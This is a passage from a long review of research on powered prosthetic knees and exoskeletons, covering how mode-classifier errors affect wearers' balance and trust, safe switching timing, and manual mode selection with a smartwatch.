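The errors that felt unstable generally came with larger changes in energy, but how much the man tolerated depended heavily on the phase. He felt unstable with a change of −0.3 joules in stance flexion, but not with changes of around −2 joules in pre-swing. Both amounts are small. Two joules would lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar about 20 centimetres, and 0.3 joules would lift it about three.

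Zhang, Liu and Huang point to earlier research showing that the reflexes that correct balance vary over the stride, which suggests that the demands of balance vary too. A simpler explanation is where the body's weight is. In stance flexion, the weight is moving onto the prosthetic leg, and the other foot is leaving or has left the ground. If the knee does the wrong amount of work, the other leg can't take the load. In pre-swing, the other foot has landed and is taking over the weight, so a similar error is less likely to cause a fall. It can still ruin the swing that follows, as the standing errors did.

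Work change also doesn't fully describe what the knee did, because a small change in early stance can hide a noticeable movement. For example, a knee that resists with 30 Nm while it bends 5 degrees absorbs 2.6 joules. If false settings lower the resistance to 20 Nm and the knee bends 8 degrees, it absorbs 2.8 joules. The work has changed by less than 0.2 joules, but the knee has bent 3 degrees further.

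### The larger study and critical errors

One man's opinions were limited evidence, and the group published a larger study in 2015, after moving to North Carolina. Five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees wore the powered knee while it made four kinds of mode error, at different phases and for different durations. According to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees*, a university press release that includes the study's abstract, some errors were too slight for people to notice. Errors were more noticeable if they lasted longer or happened while the person's weight was on the leg, and the worst ones involved a large change in mechanical work. Weight on the leg is only a rough guide to an error's effect, though, because the man in the pilot felt unstable when the knee used standing settings during swing flexion, when his foot was in the air.

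The motion-sensor company Xsens, whose equipment the group used, describes tests with two amputees on a level path and a ramp. It gives two examples from one of them, both with an error at heel contact. A 100-millisecond error did not affect the body's rotation, but a 300-millisecond error pitched the body forward. This agrees with the pilot and suggests that the effect of duration is not limited to treadmills or able-bodied walkers, though two examples from one person are weak evidence.

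In the pilot, the researchers had defined a critical error as any error that made the walker feel unstable. The 2015 study proposed critical errors as a new index for judging mode classifiers. The usual index, accuracy, counts all errors alike, as the Chicago trial did. Fleming and colleagues reported accuracies between 75% and 99% in studies of EMG-based classifiers, but noted that it is unclear how such figures relate to how amputees walk.

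The table below compares two imaginary classifiers over 1,000 steps of level walking, assuming that no step has more than one error. The pilot's results determine which errors count as critical.

| Error | Felt unstable in the pilot? | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp ascent in stance flexion, 300 ms | Yes | 12 | 2 |
| Standing in swing flexion, 200 ms | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Ramp descent in swing extension, 300 ms | No | 3 | 30 |
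| Any false mode, 100 ms | No | 1 | 27 |
| All errors | | 20 | 60 |
| Critical errors | | 16 | 3 |

Classifier A is right on 98% of steps and B on 94%, so A would look better in a published comparison. But A would make its wearer feel unstable 16 times in 1,000 steps and B only three times. Over a day of 3,500 steps, A would make 56 of these critical errors and B about 10.

Counting critical errors can also mislead, because it gives a wobble on a flat floor the same weight as one at the top of a staircase, where Hu and colleagues consider injury especially likely. If B's three errors all came at the top of the stairs and all of A's came on carpet, B could still be more dangerous. Ranking them properly would require multiplying the number of each kind of error by the chance that it ends in a fall, and nobody has measured those chances.

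The group later used critical errors in a test with a real classifier, the adaptive one that retrains itself on its most confident decisions. Liu and colleagues had one above-knee amputee alternate between this classifier and a fixed one, without knowing which was running, and press a button whenever he felt unstable. Halfway through, he took the socket off and put it back on, and the researchers warmed the room from 19 to 23°C, so that his muscle signals would change.

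Before the break, both classifiers got about 5% to 6% of steady-walking decisions wrong, and he never pressed the button. Afterwards, the fixed classifier's accuracy fell to 82.4% by the last trial, and he pressed the button four times, three times going down stairs and once going down a ramp. With the adaptive classifier he never pressed it, even in the first trial after the break, when the classifier's accuracy dropped below 90% and it missed two changes from level ground to a ramp.

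Most of the errors in this test did him no noticeable harm. Comparing the classifiers by accuracy would still have given the same winner, because the one that made more errors also made all the critical ones. The case for the new index is strongest when two classifiers make different kinds of error, as in the imaginary table. Accuracy is also more practical, because researchers can calculate it from recordings. To count critical errors, they need a person on a moving leg, and the count applies only to that leg. The error that buckled the knee in the pilot would have little effect on the Chicago leg, because its settings for level walking and ramp ascent are nearly identical.

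### When a switch is safe

Switching to the correct mode at the wrong moment also leaves the leg in the wrong mode for part of a stride. In the ramp experiment from the first section, Zhang and colleagues had each participant make 120 transitions, three for every combination of transition type and switching moment. They marked a moment as unsafe if any participant was unstable in even one of the three attempts.

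For the able-bodied participants, the safe window ran from the last part of stance on the old surface, when both feet were on the ground, through the swing until the prosthetic foot landed on the new surface. The two amputees had much the same window, though it lasted one phase longer when they stepped onto an upward ramp. The extra phase may mean little, because with only two people there are fewer chances for someone to report a problem.

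The window covers the part of the stride when the leg is being unloaded, is in the air or has just touched down. Switching before this window applies ramp settings while the leg is still bearing weight on the floor, and switching after it leaves the leg in walking settings while it bears weight on the ramp. This fits the pilot, where errors did the most damage as the leg took the walker's weight.

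The researchers then compared the work changes from badly timed switches with the tolerable range they had worked out for each phase in the larger error study. The table shows averages for the able-bodied participants stepping onto an upward ramp. The third column converts these to joules for a person weighing 82 kg, about the group's average.

| When the leg had the wrong settings | Work change per kg | For 82 kg | Within the tolerable range? |
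|---|---|---|---|
| Switched too early: weight arriving on the leg | +0.072 J | +5.9 J | No |
| Switched too early: all weight on the leg | +0.019 J | +1.6 J | No |
| Switched too late: weight arriving on the leg | −0.059 J | −4.8 J | No |
| Switched too late: all weight on the leg | −0.007 J | −0.6 J | No |
| Switched too late: weight leaving the leg | −0.060 J | −4.9 J | Yes |
| Switched too late: swing flexion | −0.094 J | −7.7 J | Yes |

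With the person's whole weight on the leg, a change of about half a joule was too much, while in swing flexion nearly 8 joules was acceptable. The amputees' figures had the same pattern.

Every switch that made people unstable had a work change outside the tolerable range in at least one phase. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose work change as a general test of whether a switch is safe, which engineers could apply to other powered knees without long trials on people. The evidence partly supports this, but they calculated work changes only for the switches that had caused instability, so they did not show that safe switches stay within the range. If many harmless switches also fall outside it, the test would be of limited use.

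Their other proposal, which is easier to carry out, is for the controller to block mode changes during the phases in which a change upsets the wearer. This would keep any false alarm in those phases from switching the leg. But a correct decision that came slightly late would also have to wait for the next safe phase, leaving the leg in its old mode through most of a stance.

Work change could be used to answer only some of the questions about timing on stairs. Once the wearer is on the steps, safety also depends on step height and hip angle, which the motor's torque does not capture. The researchers did not test stairs in this experiment because their prosthetic knee could not bend far enough to climb them naturally.

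### Felt and measured instability

In the ramp experiment, Zhang and colleagues used measurements as well as opinion to judge stability. They used body-worn motion sensors to calculate whole-body angular momentum, a measure of how strongly the body is rotating about its centre of mass. They counted a person as unstable if their angular momentum went beyond the extremes recorded when the same person made a well-timed transition.

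People reported feeling unstable whenever a switch pushed their momentum out of the normal range, and also after some switches that didn't. In one trial, an amputee walked down the ramp onto level ground and the knee switched modes too late. The knee bent too far, his momentum left the normal range about 400 milliseconds after the switch, and he reported feeling unstable.

The researchers concluded that what people felt was the more sensitive and more clinically relevant measure. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on where they set the limits of the normal range. A narrower range would have caught more of the disturbances that people felt. People may also have answered "unstable" because the knee did something odd, whether or not their balance was in danger, and a choice between two words can't separate those cases.

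*Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception* (Naseri, Lee and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, used a finer scale. Seven above-knee amputees aged 23 to 71 walked along an eight-metre path on a powered knee. On each pass, the researchers altered the knee's settings for 200 milliseconds in early or mid-stance, producing an unwanted torque that bent or straightened the knee. They based the alterations on the difference between level and ramp settings, so the faults resembled mode errors, but the researchers could vary their strength. At the end of the path, the participant rated the effect on their stability as none, small, medium or large.

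The researchers first found settings that reliably felt slight, medium or large to each person, then used them in equal numbers, for a total of about 168 faults per person. If each setting had kept feeling the same, about a third of the ratings would have been "large". Only 202 of 1,118 (18%) were, with individual totals ranging from 12 to 43, so the same fault could feel different to the same person on different occasions.

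Naseri and colleagues compared the ratings with eight measurements, including step length, step width and whole-body angular momentum. The two that matched the ratings best were the angular momentum of the thigh and prosthetic shin about the knee, and the path of the centre of pressure, the point under the foot through which the ground pushes back. In ordinary stance this point travels smoothly from heel to toe, but after a fault it stalled or moved backwards.

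Even these two measures were only loosely related to how people felt. Knee momentum was associated with the ratings in four of the seven people for bending faults and in four for straightening faults, but only one person was in both groups. Centre of pressure was associated with the ratings in four people for bending faults and three for straightening faults. Whole-body angular momentum, the measure used in the earlier experiments, correlated significantly with the ratings in two people for bending faults and one for straightening faults.

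The wearer's recovery movements may explain the weak results for whole-body momentum. If a wearer reacts to a buckling knee by quickly moving the other hip, the whole body may hardly rotate. The sensors would then record a successful step, even though the wearer remembers having to save themselves. Naseri and colleagues add that participants kept changing how they recovered, which would make both the measurements and the ratings less consistent.

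This limits one use the researchers have in mind, in which the leg would monitor such signals and intervene when one of its own faults threatens the wearer's stability. A signal that tracks only one person's sense of balance, and only for one direction of torque, is a poor basis for a general safety system. The system might work if engineers fitted it to each wearer, but they would have to expose each new wearer to a series of deliberate faults to do so.

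### Harnesses, repetition and stairs

Participants in these experiments wore harnesses, so they could feel unstable but couldn't fall. They may therefore have tolerated a wobble that would frighten them on a pavement. The treadmill used in the pilot may have made a wobble more frightening, because the belt keeps moving and a walker can't recover by stopping for a moment.

Able-bodied participants are another uncertain substitute. In *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis*, King, Eveld and colleagues (2026) report that above-knee amputees on passive knees fell in 54% of the stumbles that researchers induced in a laboratory. Able-bodied people walked faster but did not fall in any of 190 similar stumbles. They had two sound legs, whereas the able-bodied people in the error experiments walked on a knee adaptor, so the difference between able-bodied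 people and amputees was probably smaller in those experiments. Still, the pilot's list of harmless errors came from someone with no amputation, and some of those errors may be harmful for many amputees.

It may also be too long because of chance. An error that upsets the walker one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of causing no upset in ten repetitions. Over 45 kinds of error, a few could easily look safer than they are.

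In the pilot, the same error came back after every three to five strides, at the same point in the stride, so the man could brace for it. The amputees in the 2023 study did not know which fault was coming or when, but they knew that each pass would probably contain one. A wearer at home whose leg makes an error once in several hundred steps has no such warning. The 2023 study had few "large" ratings, perhaps because people were learning to cope. If so, a first, unexpected fault would be worse than the average ratings indicate. But people who have to rate every walk pay closer attention to the leg than someone carrying shopping, and may report disturbances they would otherwise ignore.

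The false modes also ended on schedule. A real classifier has no timer that restores the right mode after 300 milliseconds.

The largest gap is that nobody in these experiments deliberately triggered a wrong mode on stairs. The pilot and the 2023 study used only level walking, and the timing experiment added only a ramp. Yet when Liu and colleagues let a fallible classifier control the leg on stairs as well, three of the four errors their participant felt happened while he was walking down the stairs.

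Zhang, Liu and Huang expected critical errors to lower a wearer's confidence in the leg even when the errors caused no fall. A question about balance after each trial could not test that expectation.

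## Trust in ankle exoskeletons that fail on a set share of steps

To find out whether errors lower a wearer's confidence, researchers need to use a device that fails at a known rate and ask about more than balance. Leia Stirling's group at the University of Michigan has done this with a powered ankle exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn over an intact leg. Participants wore a Dephy ExoBoot on each leg. Its motor pulls a belt that helps the ankle push off at the end of stance.

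The exoskeleton can stand in for a powered leg because researchers can set its error rate exactly by programming it to skip pushes. But its wearers are able-bodied, and when it fails they go without help for a step, whereas a prosthetic knee in the wrong mode can buckle under its wearer. People would probably tolerate a buckling knee less than a skipped push, but the experiments can't show how much less.

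### Thirty-two missed pushes

*Users Maintain Task Accuracy and Gait Characteristics During Missed Exoskeleton Actuations* (Wu, Baum and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 15 people walked on a treadmill while aiming their heels at the middle of a 32-centimetre target. After 30 minutes of practice with exoskeleton boots that always worked, the participants took 1,900 strides. On 32 of these (1.7%), one boot gave no push. The failures came at random intervals of 20 to 100 strides, and after each one the boot took up to three strides to return to full strength.

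Step length, step width and accuracy stayed the same, even on strides without a push. The ankle extended less on those strides, and people compensated by lifting the thigh further as the leg swung forward. Their hips and knees were back to normal by the second stride after a failure.

The weaker push-off is a sign of reliance. Earlier research on the same boots found that wearers used their own calf muscles less as they got used to the help. Wu and colleagues suggest that their participants had done the same, so their push-off was weaker when the motor didn't help.

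The researchers reasoned that people who had lost trust in the exoskeletons would start preparing for failures, for example by lifting the thigh higher on every stride. They compared strides before the 17th failure with later ones, found no such change, and concluded that participants still trusted the exoskeletons.

This inference is weak because it rests on movement alone. A wearer could have stopped trusting the boots and still walked normally, since correcting 32 strides takes less effort than guarding against failure on all 1,900. If trust fell after the first or second failure, most of the "early" strides would already reflect the lower level, and the comparison would miss the drop. The conclusion also omits one difference in the statistics between early and late strides, which was how far the knee straightened during stance. Two of the same researchers were more cautious in a later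 paper, *Measuring Trust for Exoskeleton Systems*, where Stirling, Wu and Peng (2024) write that they would not use movement coordination alone to tell people who trust a device from people who don't.

### Five error rates

In 2023, Wu and Stirling raised the error rate and asked the wearers for their opinions in *Impact of Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms on Step Characteristics*. They tested 22 able-bodied people, aged 25 on average, with controllers that failed on 0%, 2%, 5%, 7% or 10% of strides. Everyone used each controller twice. One group of 11 started with no failures, worked up to 10% and came back down, while the other started at 10%, went down to zero and came back up. Each trial lasted 300 strides, or 600 at the 2% rate so that it contained enough failures.

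After each trial, participants rated the controller from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings and the largest share of strides on which the boots could have given less than full help. This share is higher than the error rate because the boots gave only 50% of their normal torque on the first stride after a failure and 80% on the second.

| Strides with no push | Strides with less than full help | Predictability | Support | Willingness to use again |
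|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.93 | 3.98 | 3.95 |
| 2% | 6% | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.23 |
| 5% | 15% | 2.66 | 3.43 | 2.82 |
| 7% | 21% | 2.64 | 3.57 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 30% | 2.53 | 3.33 | 2.14 |

Average ratings of predictability and willingness both fell below the midpoint of 3 between the 2% and 5% error rates. Wu and Stirling describe this as the point where opinions turned from positive to negative, and propose it as a guide to how accurate such devices need to be. This reading fits the willingness ratings, where 3 meant "neutral", but a 3 for predictability meant "moderately predictable", so an average of 2.66 isn't clearly negative.

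Ratings of predictability and willingness to use the controller both dropped most between no failures and failures on 2% of steps, so they also give no sign of a threshold below which errors were harmless. Predictability then levelled off, perhaps because users found a boot that sometimes failed unpredictable however often it failed. Willingness to use the controller fell again between 7% and 10%.

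Ratings of support held up best and never fell below neutral. Wu and Stirling suggest that some people may have called the boots supportive because they could feel them pushing, whether or not the push helped. Individual ratings varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of about one point on most questions. Everyone also used an error-free controller, and comparison with it may have lowered their ratings of the others.

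The range of 2% to 5% may not apply to powered legs, even though the adaptive classifier that Spanias tested falls within it, with errors on 3.97% of steps. A skipped push is easy to feel but seldom dangerous, which puts it between the mode errors that nobody notices and the critical ones. Stirling and colleagues cite a finding that people can notice a change in an ankle exoskeleton's timing as small as 2.8% of a stride, or 28 milliseconds in a one-second stride. A prosthetic leg could have a higher acceptable error rate if most of its errors were slight, or a much lower one if they threatened a fall.

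Foot placement was worse than in 2022. Ten of the 22 people placed their feet outside the target, on average, in at least one trial, and 20 drifted further from its centre during at least one trial. Yet people's average rating of their own accuracy stayed between "moderately" and "very" accurate at every error rate. Wu and Stirling suggest that experience with the worse controllers reduced trust and disturbed people's coordination with the boots. But people missed the target in seven of the 44 trials with no failures and in seven of the 44 with 10% failures, so the error rate during a trial can't explain the misses. Some people may just have drifted back because the treadmill was slightly too fast for them.

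### Extra effort on strides that went well

The averages show little about how individuals coped. In *Emergent Gait Strategies Defined by Cluster Analysis When Using Imperfect Exoskeleton Algorithms*, Wu and Stirling (2024) looked again at the same 22 people, but only at strides on which the boots had worked normally. Any change on those strides would reflect how the person walked in general rather than an immediate reaction to a missed push.

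For each leg in each trial, the researchers collected 114 numbers describing joint angles, accuracy and the activity of seven muscles. They condensed these numbers and grouped the resulting records with k-means clustering, which divides records into a chosen number of groups so that each record is closest to its own group's average. Five groups fitted best, but only slightly better than some other numbers of groups, so the five strategies in the table are a convenient summary rather than natural types of walker. The changes are relative to the end of the practice session, and an average distance of up to 160 mm counted as acceptable.

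| Strategy | Main change | Distance from target centre | Rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | Almost none | 82 mm | 3.51 |
| Lifting from the hip | Thigh lifted 2° further; a muscle at the front of the thigh 34% more active in swing | 117 mm | 3.78 |
| Pushing off harder | Ankle extended 4.5° further; a calf muscle 46% more active in stance | 76 mm | 3.71 |
| Working harder in swing | Ankle extended 4.8° further; a hip muscle 98% more active in swing | 108 mm | 3.06 |
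| Little change, off target | Few changes in joint movement | 241 mm | 3.84 |

The middle three strategies kept the foot on target through extra muscle work, which defeats the purpose of a device meant to save effort. In 2022, people lifted from the hip only around a failure, but in this study some did it on strides when the boots were helping normally, presumably because they had come to expect failures. *Even robots make mistakes*, DeLacey's University of Michigan article about the study, quotes Stirling as saying that not everybody will respond to technology in the same way.

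The order in which people experienced the error rates affected their strategy. In the first trial, 10 of the 11 people who started with the 10% controller used something other than the "little change" strategy on at least one leg, compared with 2 of the 11 who started with no errors. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, the group that started with no errors used the "little change" strategy in 54% of the records, compared with 28% for the other group.

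Errors seem to have caused the extra effort, but when people in the second group moved on to controllers with few or no failures, ten of the 11 still extended the ankle or lifted the hip more than they had during practice. In the first group, six people kept the easy strategy on at least one leg throughout, three switched to a more effortful one and stayed with it, and two mostly missed the target.

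Wu and Stirling interpret the lasting effort as a possible loss of trust, but it could also be habit. In an earlier study they cite, some people developed a way of walking with these boots and kept it for five minutes after the motors were off, when there was no help left to trust or distrust. Wu and Stirling's participants may also have still been adapting, because they had 15 minutes of practice, and other researchers have estimated that people may need up to 109 minutes to adapt fully to a different ankle exoskeleton. No group walked all ten trials without errors, so the experiment can't separate the lasting effects of failures from the effects of more time in the boots.

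Extra effort can be a sensible precaution while a boot is failing on one stride in ten, but it is wasted once the boot is reliable again. Wu and Stirling recommend keeping errors below 5% to 7%, the level at which the first group began to walk less efficiently. They also recommend letting people get used to an exoskeleton in settings where it rarely fails before they take it onto rough ground. They don't know how long a device must work correctly before a wary user relaxes.

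The ratings of support would not have revealed most of this. Only the people working harder in swing rated the boots significantly less supportive than did those who had hardly changed their walking. People who lifted from the hip or pushed off harder gave ratings at least as high as those from anyone who walked easily. Their foot placement was also acceptable, so a researcher without muscle and joint recordings would have counted them as successful, satisfied users.

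### Measuring trust directly

Stirling and colleagues made proposals in 2024 to address this problem. They start from John Lee and Katrina See's standard definition of trust as the attitude that another person or machine will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See, both researchers, divided the basis for trust into performance (what the system can do), process (how it works) and purpose (why it exists). Stirling and colleagues suggest pairing questions about each of these with observations of what people do. The table gives some of their examples.

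| Basis for trust | Question for the wearer | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well did it work out your intent to move? | Extra hip movement, or muscles opposing the motor |
| Process | Do you trust it to act at the right time? | Eye movements that suggest confusion |
| Purpose | In which situations would you use it? | Where, and for what tasks, people use it |

They advise against adding up the answers into a single score, because each problem needs a different fix. A wearer who finds the push badly timed needs a better controller, while one who doesn't understand it may need training. More trust isn't always better, either. People who overestimate an exoskeleton may take it onto ground it can't handle, and those who underestimate it may work against it or stop using it.

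Some observations are still ambiguous. A wearer who opposes the motor may distrust it, or may just find the timing uncomfortable. The researchers therefore suggest following the same person over time and checking whether their answers to questions agree with the observations.

The kind of fault may also matter more than the amount of help lost. In *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton*, Velasco-Guillen, Bliek and colleagues (2024) weakened the device steadily instead of making it skip strides. Ten healthy people walked for 30 seconds with normal help and then 30 seconds with a simulated fault in the device's spring. They noticed the loss, rating support at 2.2 with the most severe fault on a scale where 4 meant "the same". But their ratings of confidence, security and dependability did not differ significantly between conditions.

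One explanation is that a weak device can still be predictable. However, all three trust ratings were lowest for the most severe uncorrected fault, and a study of ten people could easily miss a real difference. Thirty seconds is also a short time in which to lose trust.

### A gripper whose mistakes people could fix

In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, Chang, Torres and Stuart (2025) tested a wearable robotic gripper on nine able-bodied people with an average age of 22.6. They measured trust with a questionnaire and recorded how people handled errors. The gripper closed when its motor turned or when the wearer bent their wrist back. This built-in override let the wearer finish the grasp if the motor stopped too early.

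Participants told the gripper to open and close. They believed it recognised their voices, but a researcher secretly worked the controls. They moved 81 foam blocks in three rounds of 27. The first and last rounds had no errors. In the middle round, the motor stopped after only 20% to 60% of the movement needed on 12 of the 27 grasps (44%).

People recovered from most of these errors with their wrists. They dropped no more than one block in nine on average, and the number of drops, the time taken and the reported workload did not change significantly from the first round. Their trust, measured by a 14-item questionnaire, still fell significantly. It returned to about its original level in the last round, although people had been told to rate their whole experience with the gripper, including the errors.

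A system can therefore lose its user's trust even when it performs as well as before. The unchanged times and workload may hide an effect of the errors. People were faster and found the task easier in the last round than in the first, so practice may have cancelled out a slowdown. After the errors stopped, people still applied force to the gripper more quickly at the start of each transfer than they had in the first round, which could be leftover wariness or more practice.

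The recovery of trust is encouraging, but the conditions favoured it. Chang and colleagues had demonstrated an error and its remedy beforehand and warned that the prototype might malfunction. Some participants spoke louder or leaned towards the microphone after an error, apparently blaming their own voices. The worst possible outcome was a dropped piece of foam, whereas someone whose prosthetic knee has given way on the stairs may take much longer to trust it again.

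Age is another reason for caution, since most of the exoskeleton wearers were in their twenties and many leg amputees are older. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared younger and older adults' trust in assistive robots that made deliberate mistakes. Younger adults lost trust in a bathing robot at first but regained it while the mistakes continued, whereas their trust in a feeding robot fell and stayed low. Older adults showed no significant change in trust in the feeding robot. The difference between the two tasks suggests that the same person may also react differently to errors in an exoskeleton boot and in a prosthetic leg.

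### What prosthesis users say

*Perceptions of prosthetic attention among lower limb prosthesis users* (2023) reports on five focus groups with 30 people. Participants said they attended to the prosthesis to avoid falling, check how the socket fitted, and learn new ways of doing things. They also said they could give it less attention if they could trust it to do what they wanted.

An unreliable leg takes up its user's attention, which accuracy figures don't measure. A person who has to think about every step has less attention for a conversation or for traffic. Researchers lacked a good way to measure this. *Prosthetic Attention in Lower Limb Prosthesis Users* (2024), a University of Washington information sheet for volunteers, describes a project to develop a questionnaire. How little attention users give the leg won't reflect only their trust in it, because a painful socket draws attention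 even when the knee works well.

*Development of the ECLIPSE model of meaningful outcome domains* (Ostler, Dickinson and colleagues, 2024) combined 40 qualitative studies covering 539 people with leg prostheses. In several of these studies, people said they needed to trust the prosthesis, and the knee in particular, not to give way or break. One person whose prosthesis had broken described gaining and losing trust in it more than once. In a study of six current and former members of the Canadian military, participants feared falling because they did not trust the knee to respond properly, and this affected their mood and their willingness to take part in daily activities. Others said a prosthesis they trusted made them feel able to do almost anything.

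These accounts are about prostheses in general, and few can have involved a motorised knee. But unlike the laboratory volunteers, the people who gave them already rely on a device. The accounts also show that a wearer's trust depends on the whole device, so improving the mode classifier will not restore the confidence of someone who worries that the leg will break.

People with arm and hand prostheses can often manage a task with the other hand, a choice that most leg users lack. For *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback*, Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) surveyed 37 people with upper-limb differences and interviewed 15. Interviewees often said they valued reliability over extra functions. One estimated that a prosthesis might work 90% or 95% of the time and gave the remaining failures as a reason for not always wearing it. Others kept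 watching the hand because they could not trust it to do what they expected. For *What do users and their aiding professionals want from future devices*, Einfeldt, Rebmann and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 32 users and professionals, and a prosthesis that functions properly was one of the three main topics.

The interviewee's 5% is close to the rate at which the exoskeleton wearers' willingness turned negative. This is probably a coincidence, because the interviewee gave a rough impression and the two devices fail in different ways. But both cases suggest that people may reject a device that works nearly all the time because they can't predict when it will fail.

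### When trust and reliance come apart

Trust is what a user expects of a machine, and reliance is how far the user lets it act. The gripper study shows that trust can fall without reliance falling. In the round with errors, participants trusted the gripper less, but every time they kept their wrists still until the motor had stopped, and only then decided whether to help. They lost little by waiting, since they could always finish the grasp themselves.

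People with a prosthetic leg may have to keep relying on it even if they distrust it. An exoskeleton wearer can switch the boots off and walk normally, but an amputee who takes off the prosthesis needs crutches or a wheelchair. The number of hours someone wears a prosthetic leg is therefore weak evidence that they trust it. Users who distrust the leg may instead avoid certain routes, hold handrails or concentrate more on each step.

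When wearers compensate for a problem, both kinds of measurement can miss it, as happened when the exoskeleton wearers pushed off harder. Something similar may happen with a powered leg. The three amputees in the study by Azocar and colleagues kept pulling back with the hip, a habit from using passive knees. A powered leg may seem to work well partly because its wearer has learned to guard against it.

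Nobody has yet shown how trust develops over months of use at home. The experiments took place in laboratories, with errors far more frequent than a finished product should have. *User-centered design of a personal-use exoskeleton* reports on ten people with spinal cord injuries who trained with a walking exoskeleton. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly between the first, 11th and 21st sessions, and most of them rated safety among the most important features. But satisfaction is different from trust, and the study did not introduce errors to see how people reacted.

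A home study would need to record the device's errors alongside the wearer's muscle activity, daily activities and opinions. It could show whether the wearer's extra effort fades after weeks without a failure, and whether one fall undoes months of good experience. It could also test whether a leg that works for weeks at a time, as users say they want, would let its wearer stop thinking about it and leave them unprepared for the next error.

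## Letting the wearer choose the mode from a smartwatch

A wearer who chooses the mode doesn't need to trust the leg's guess. Tucker and colleagues describe manual switching as nearly unambiguous, and in 2015 they presumed that this was why many commercial devices favoured it. But the wearer has to think about the leg at every change of activity and do something that walking itself doesn't require.

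### Fobs, phones and bouncing on the forefoot

Ottobock's C-Leg, a passive knee, has had several kinds of manual control. It adjusts itself during ordinary walking, but the wearer can also select extra modes for activities such as inline skating. An older version had a remote control. Ottobock's *C-Leg Modes; 1St Mode, 2Nd Mode And 3Rd Mode* instructs wearers to keep the leg still, activate the remote, and choose a mode within three seconds, before the remote deactivates itself. The remote works only between 30 and 70 centimetres from the knee.

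Ottobock's *C-Leg 3C98-3/3C88-3* describes changing modes on a later version with a phone app or a movement pattern. For the pattern, the wearer places the prosthetic leg slightly back, bounces on the forefoot three or four times within a second, and holds still for another second. After a beep and a vibration, the wearer brings the feet together and holds still again until a second signal confirms the change. Ottobock tells wearers to check the mode before taking the first step.

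In 2025, Lang, Laubscher and other engineers at the University of Michigan tried a watch instead. They argue in *Vibrotactile Haptic and Gesture Feedback in a Smartwatch* that repeatedly taking out a fob or phone would be slow, tedious and indiscreet. The table compares the four methods, and the times for the fob and phone are rough estimates.

| Method | What the wearer does | Time | Attention and discretion |
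|---|---|---|---|
| Key fob or remote | Takes it out, activates it and chooses a mode | Several seconds | Needs a free hand; visible to others |
| Phone app | Takes out the phone, connects to the leg and chooses a mode | Several seconds, or longer if Bluetooth is off | Needs a free hand and eyes on the screen; visible |
| Body movement | Bounces, holds still, brings the feet together and holds still | About 3 seconds or more | Leaves the hands free; interrupts walking and looks odd |
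| Smartwatch | Swipes across the screen | The swipe plus about 0.13 seconds | Needs a free hand and sometimes a glance; easy to miss |

Current commercial powered knees mostly rely on the wearer's movements to select the mode. Össur's *Instructions for Use Power Knee* describes a knee that adapts automatically but has "several different states that the patient must learn to recognize and activate". To lock the knee for standing, the wearer bends it, puts some weight on it and holds the position for three seconds. To climb stairs, the wearer stops at the bottom, places the prosthetic foot flat on the first step and puts weight on it so that the knee detects the stairs. A wearer who reaches the top with the prosthetic foot leading must stand evenly on both feet for three seconds before walking on.

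Users of Össur's Power Knee must also wait for its controller to recognise the sitting motion before the knee will bend, according to University of Michigan's *Expanding a commercial robotic prosthetic leg's benefits with advanced control* (2025), a news article about the Power Knee study by Best and colleagues. Össur's *The Evolution of Powered Prosthetics Continues* (2025) describes a firmware update that should remove some of these delays by making sitting easier to trigger and letting users walk away from stairs without stopping. Reboocon Bionics' *Intuy Knee NEO, RISE, and PRO* (2026) advertises motorised knees that detect when the wearer gets on or off a bicycle. Both product descriptions come from the manufacturers and give no error rates.

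### Swiping between four modes

The Michigan leg has a motorised knee and ankle and four modes: walking (including ramps), stair ascent, stair descent, and sitting and standing. The watch, a Google Pixel Watch 2, connects to the leg over Wi-Fi and shows one mode in each quarter of the screen. To choose a mode, the wearer swipes from its quarter to the opposite side. The watch then highlights the new mode and vibrates in that mode's pattern. A flick of the wrist within three seconds restores the previous mode.

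Lang and colleagues tested the system with one above-knee amputee, a 24-year-old man who had lost his leg ten years earlier. After about an hour of practice, he completed 15 laps of a circuit with two stools, a ramp, a five-step staircase and a level stretch, choosing every mode himself. In 360 transitions, he never swiped to a wrong mode and had to repeat a swipe only once.

This is a good result, but 360 transitions are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If he had a one in 120 chance of a wrong swipe each time, he would have had about a 5% chance of making none. At 100 transitions a day, that error rate would mean nearly one mistake a day. He was also young and repeating a familiar route, so others may do worse.

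Manual selection has a larger advantage on steps that need no mode change. In the earlier invented example of a 3,500-step day, a leg that changes mode only after a swipe would avoid all 71 unwanted switches, unless the wearer touched the watch by accident.

The drawback was in the transitions between modes. To start up the stairs, the man led with the prosthetic leg, paused with it in mid-swing above the first step while he swiped, and always used the handrails for balance. He also paused at the top at first, but with practice this pause almost disappeared. Lang and colleagues point out that holding the leg in the air would be especially tiring for people with weak residual limbs. It would also be awkward for anyone with a cane in one hand and shopping in the other.

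These pauses put most of the switches at a good point in the stride. Nobody told the man when to swipe, but he mostly chose moments like those in the safe window that Zhang and colleagues found on ramps.

The vibrations worked less well. Before the test he could easily tell the patterns apart, but while walking he had trouble noticing and distinguishing them. He said a pattern "was there in the background", and he began to notice it more with experience. The watch's motor was weak, and he was busy walking and choosing modes. The delay after a swipe sometimes made him look at the screen to check that the leg had changed mode.

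The watch and leg also lost synchronisation once, which caused the double swipe and eventually forced a restart. Another time, he accidentally pressed the watch's crown, which hid the app. The battery lasted only 3.5 hours with the app running, far short of a day's use.

Lang and colleagues switched off the leg's automatic classifier for this study. They propose using the watch to override the classifier's mistakes, but they didn't test this, and they left testing of the wrist flick to future work. The 360 transitions therefore show that one man could choose the leg's mode by hand, but not that he could correct a wrong automatic decision.

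### Mode awareness and mode confusion

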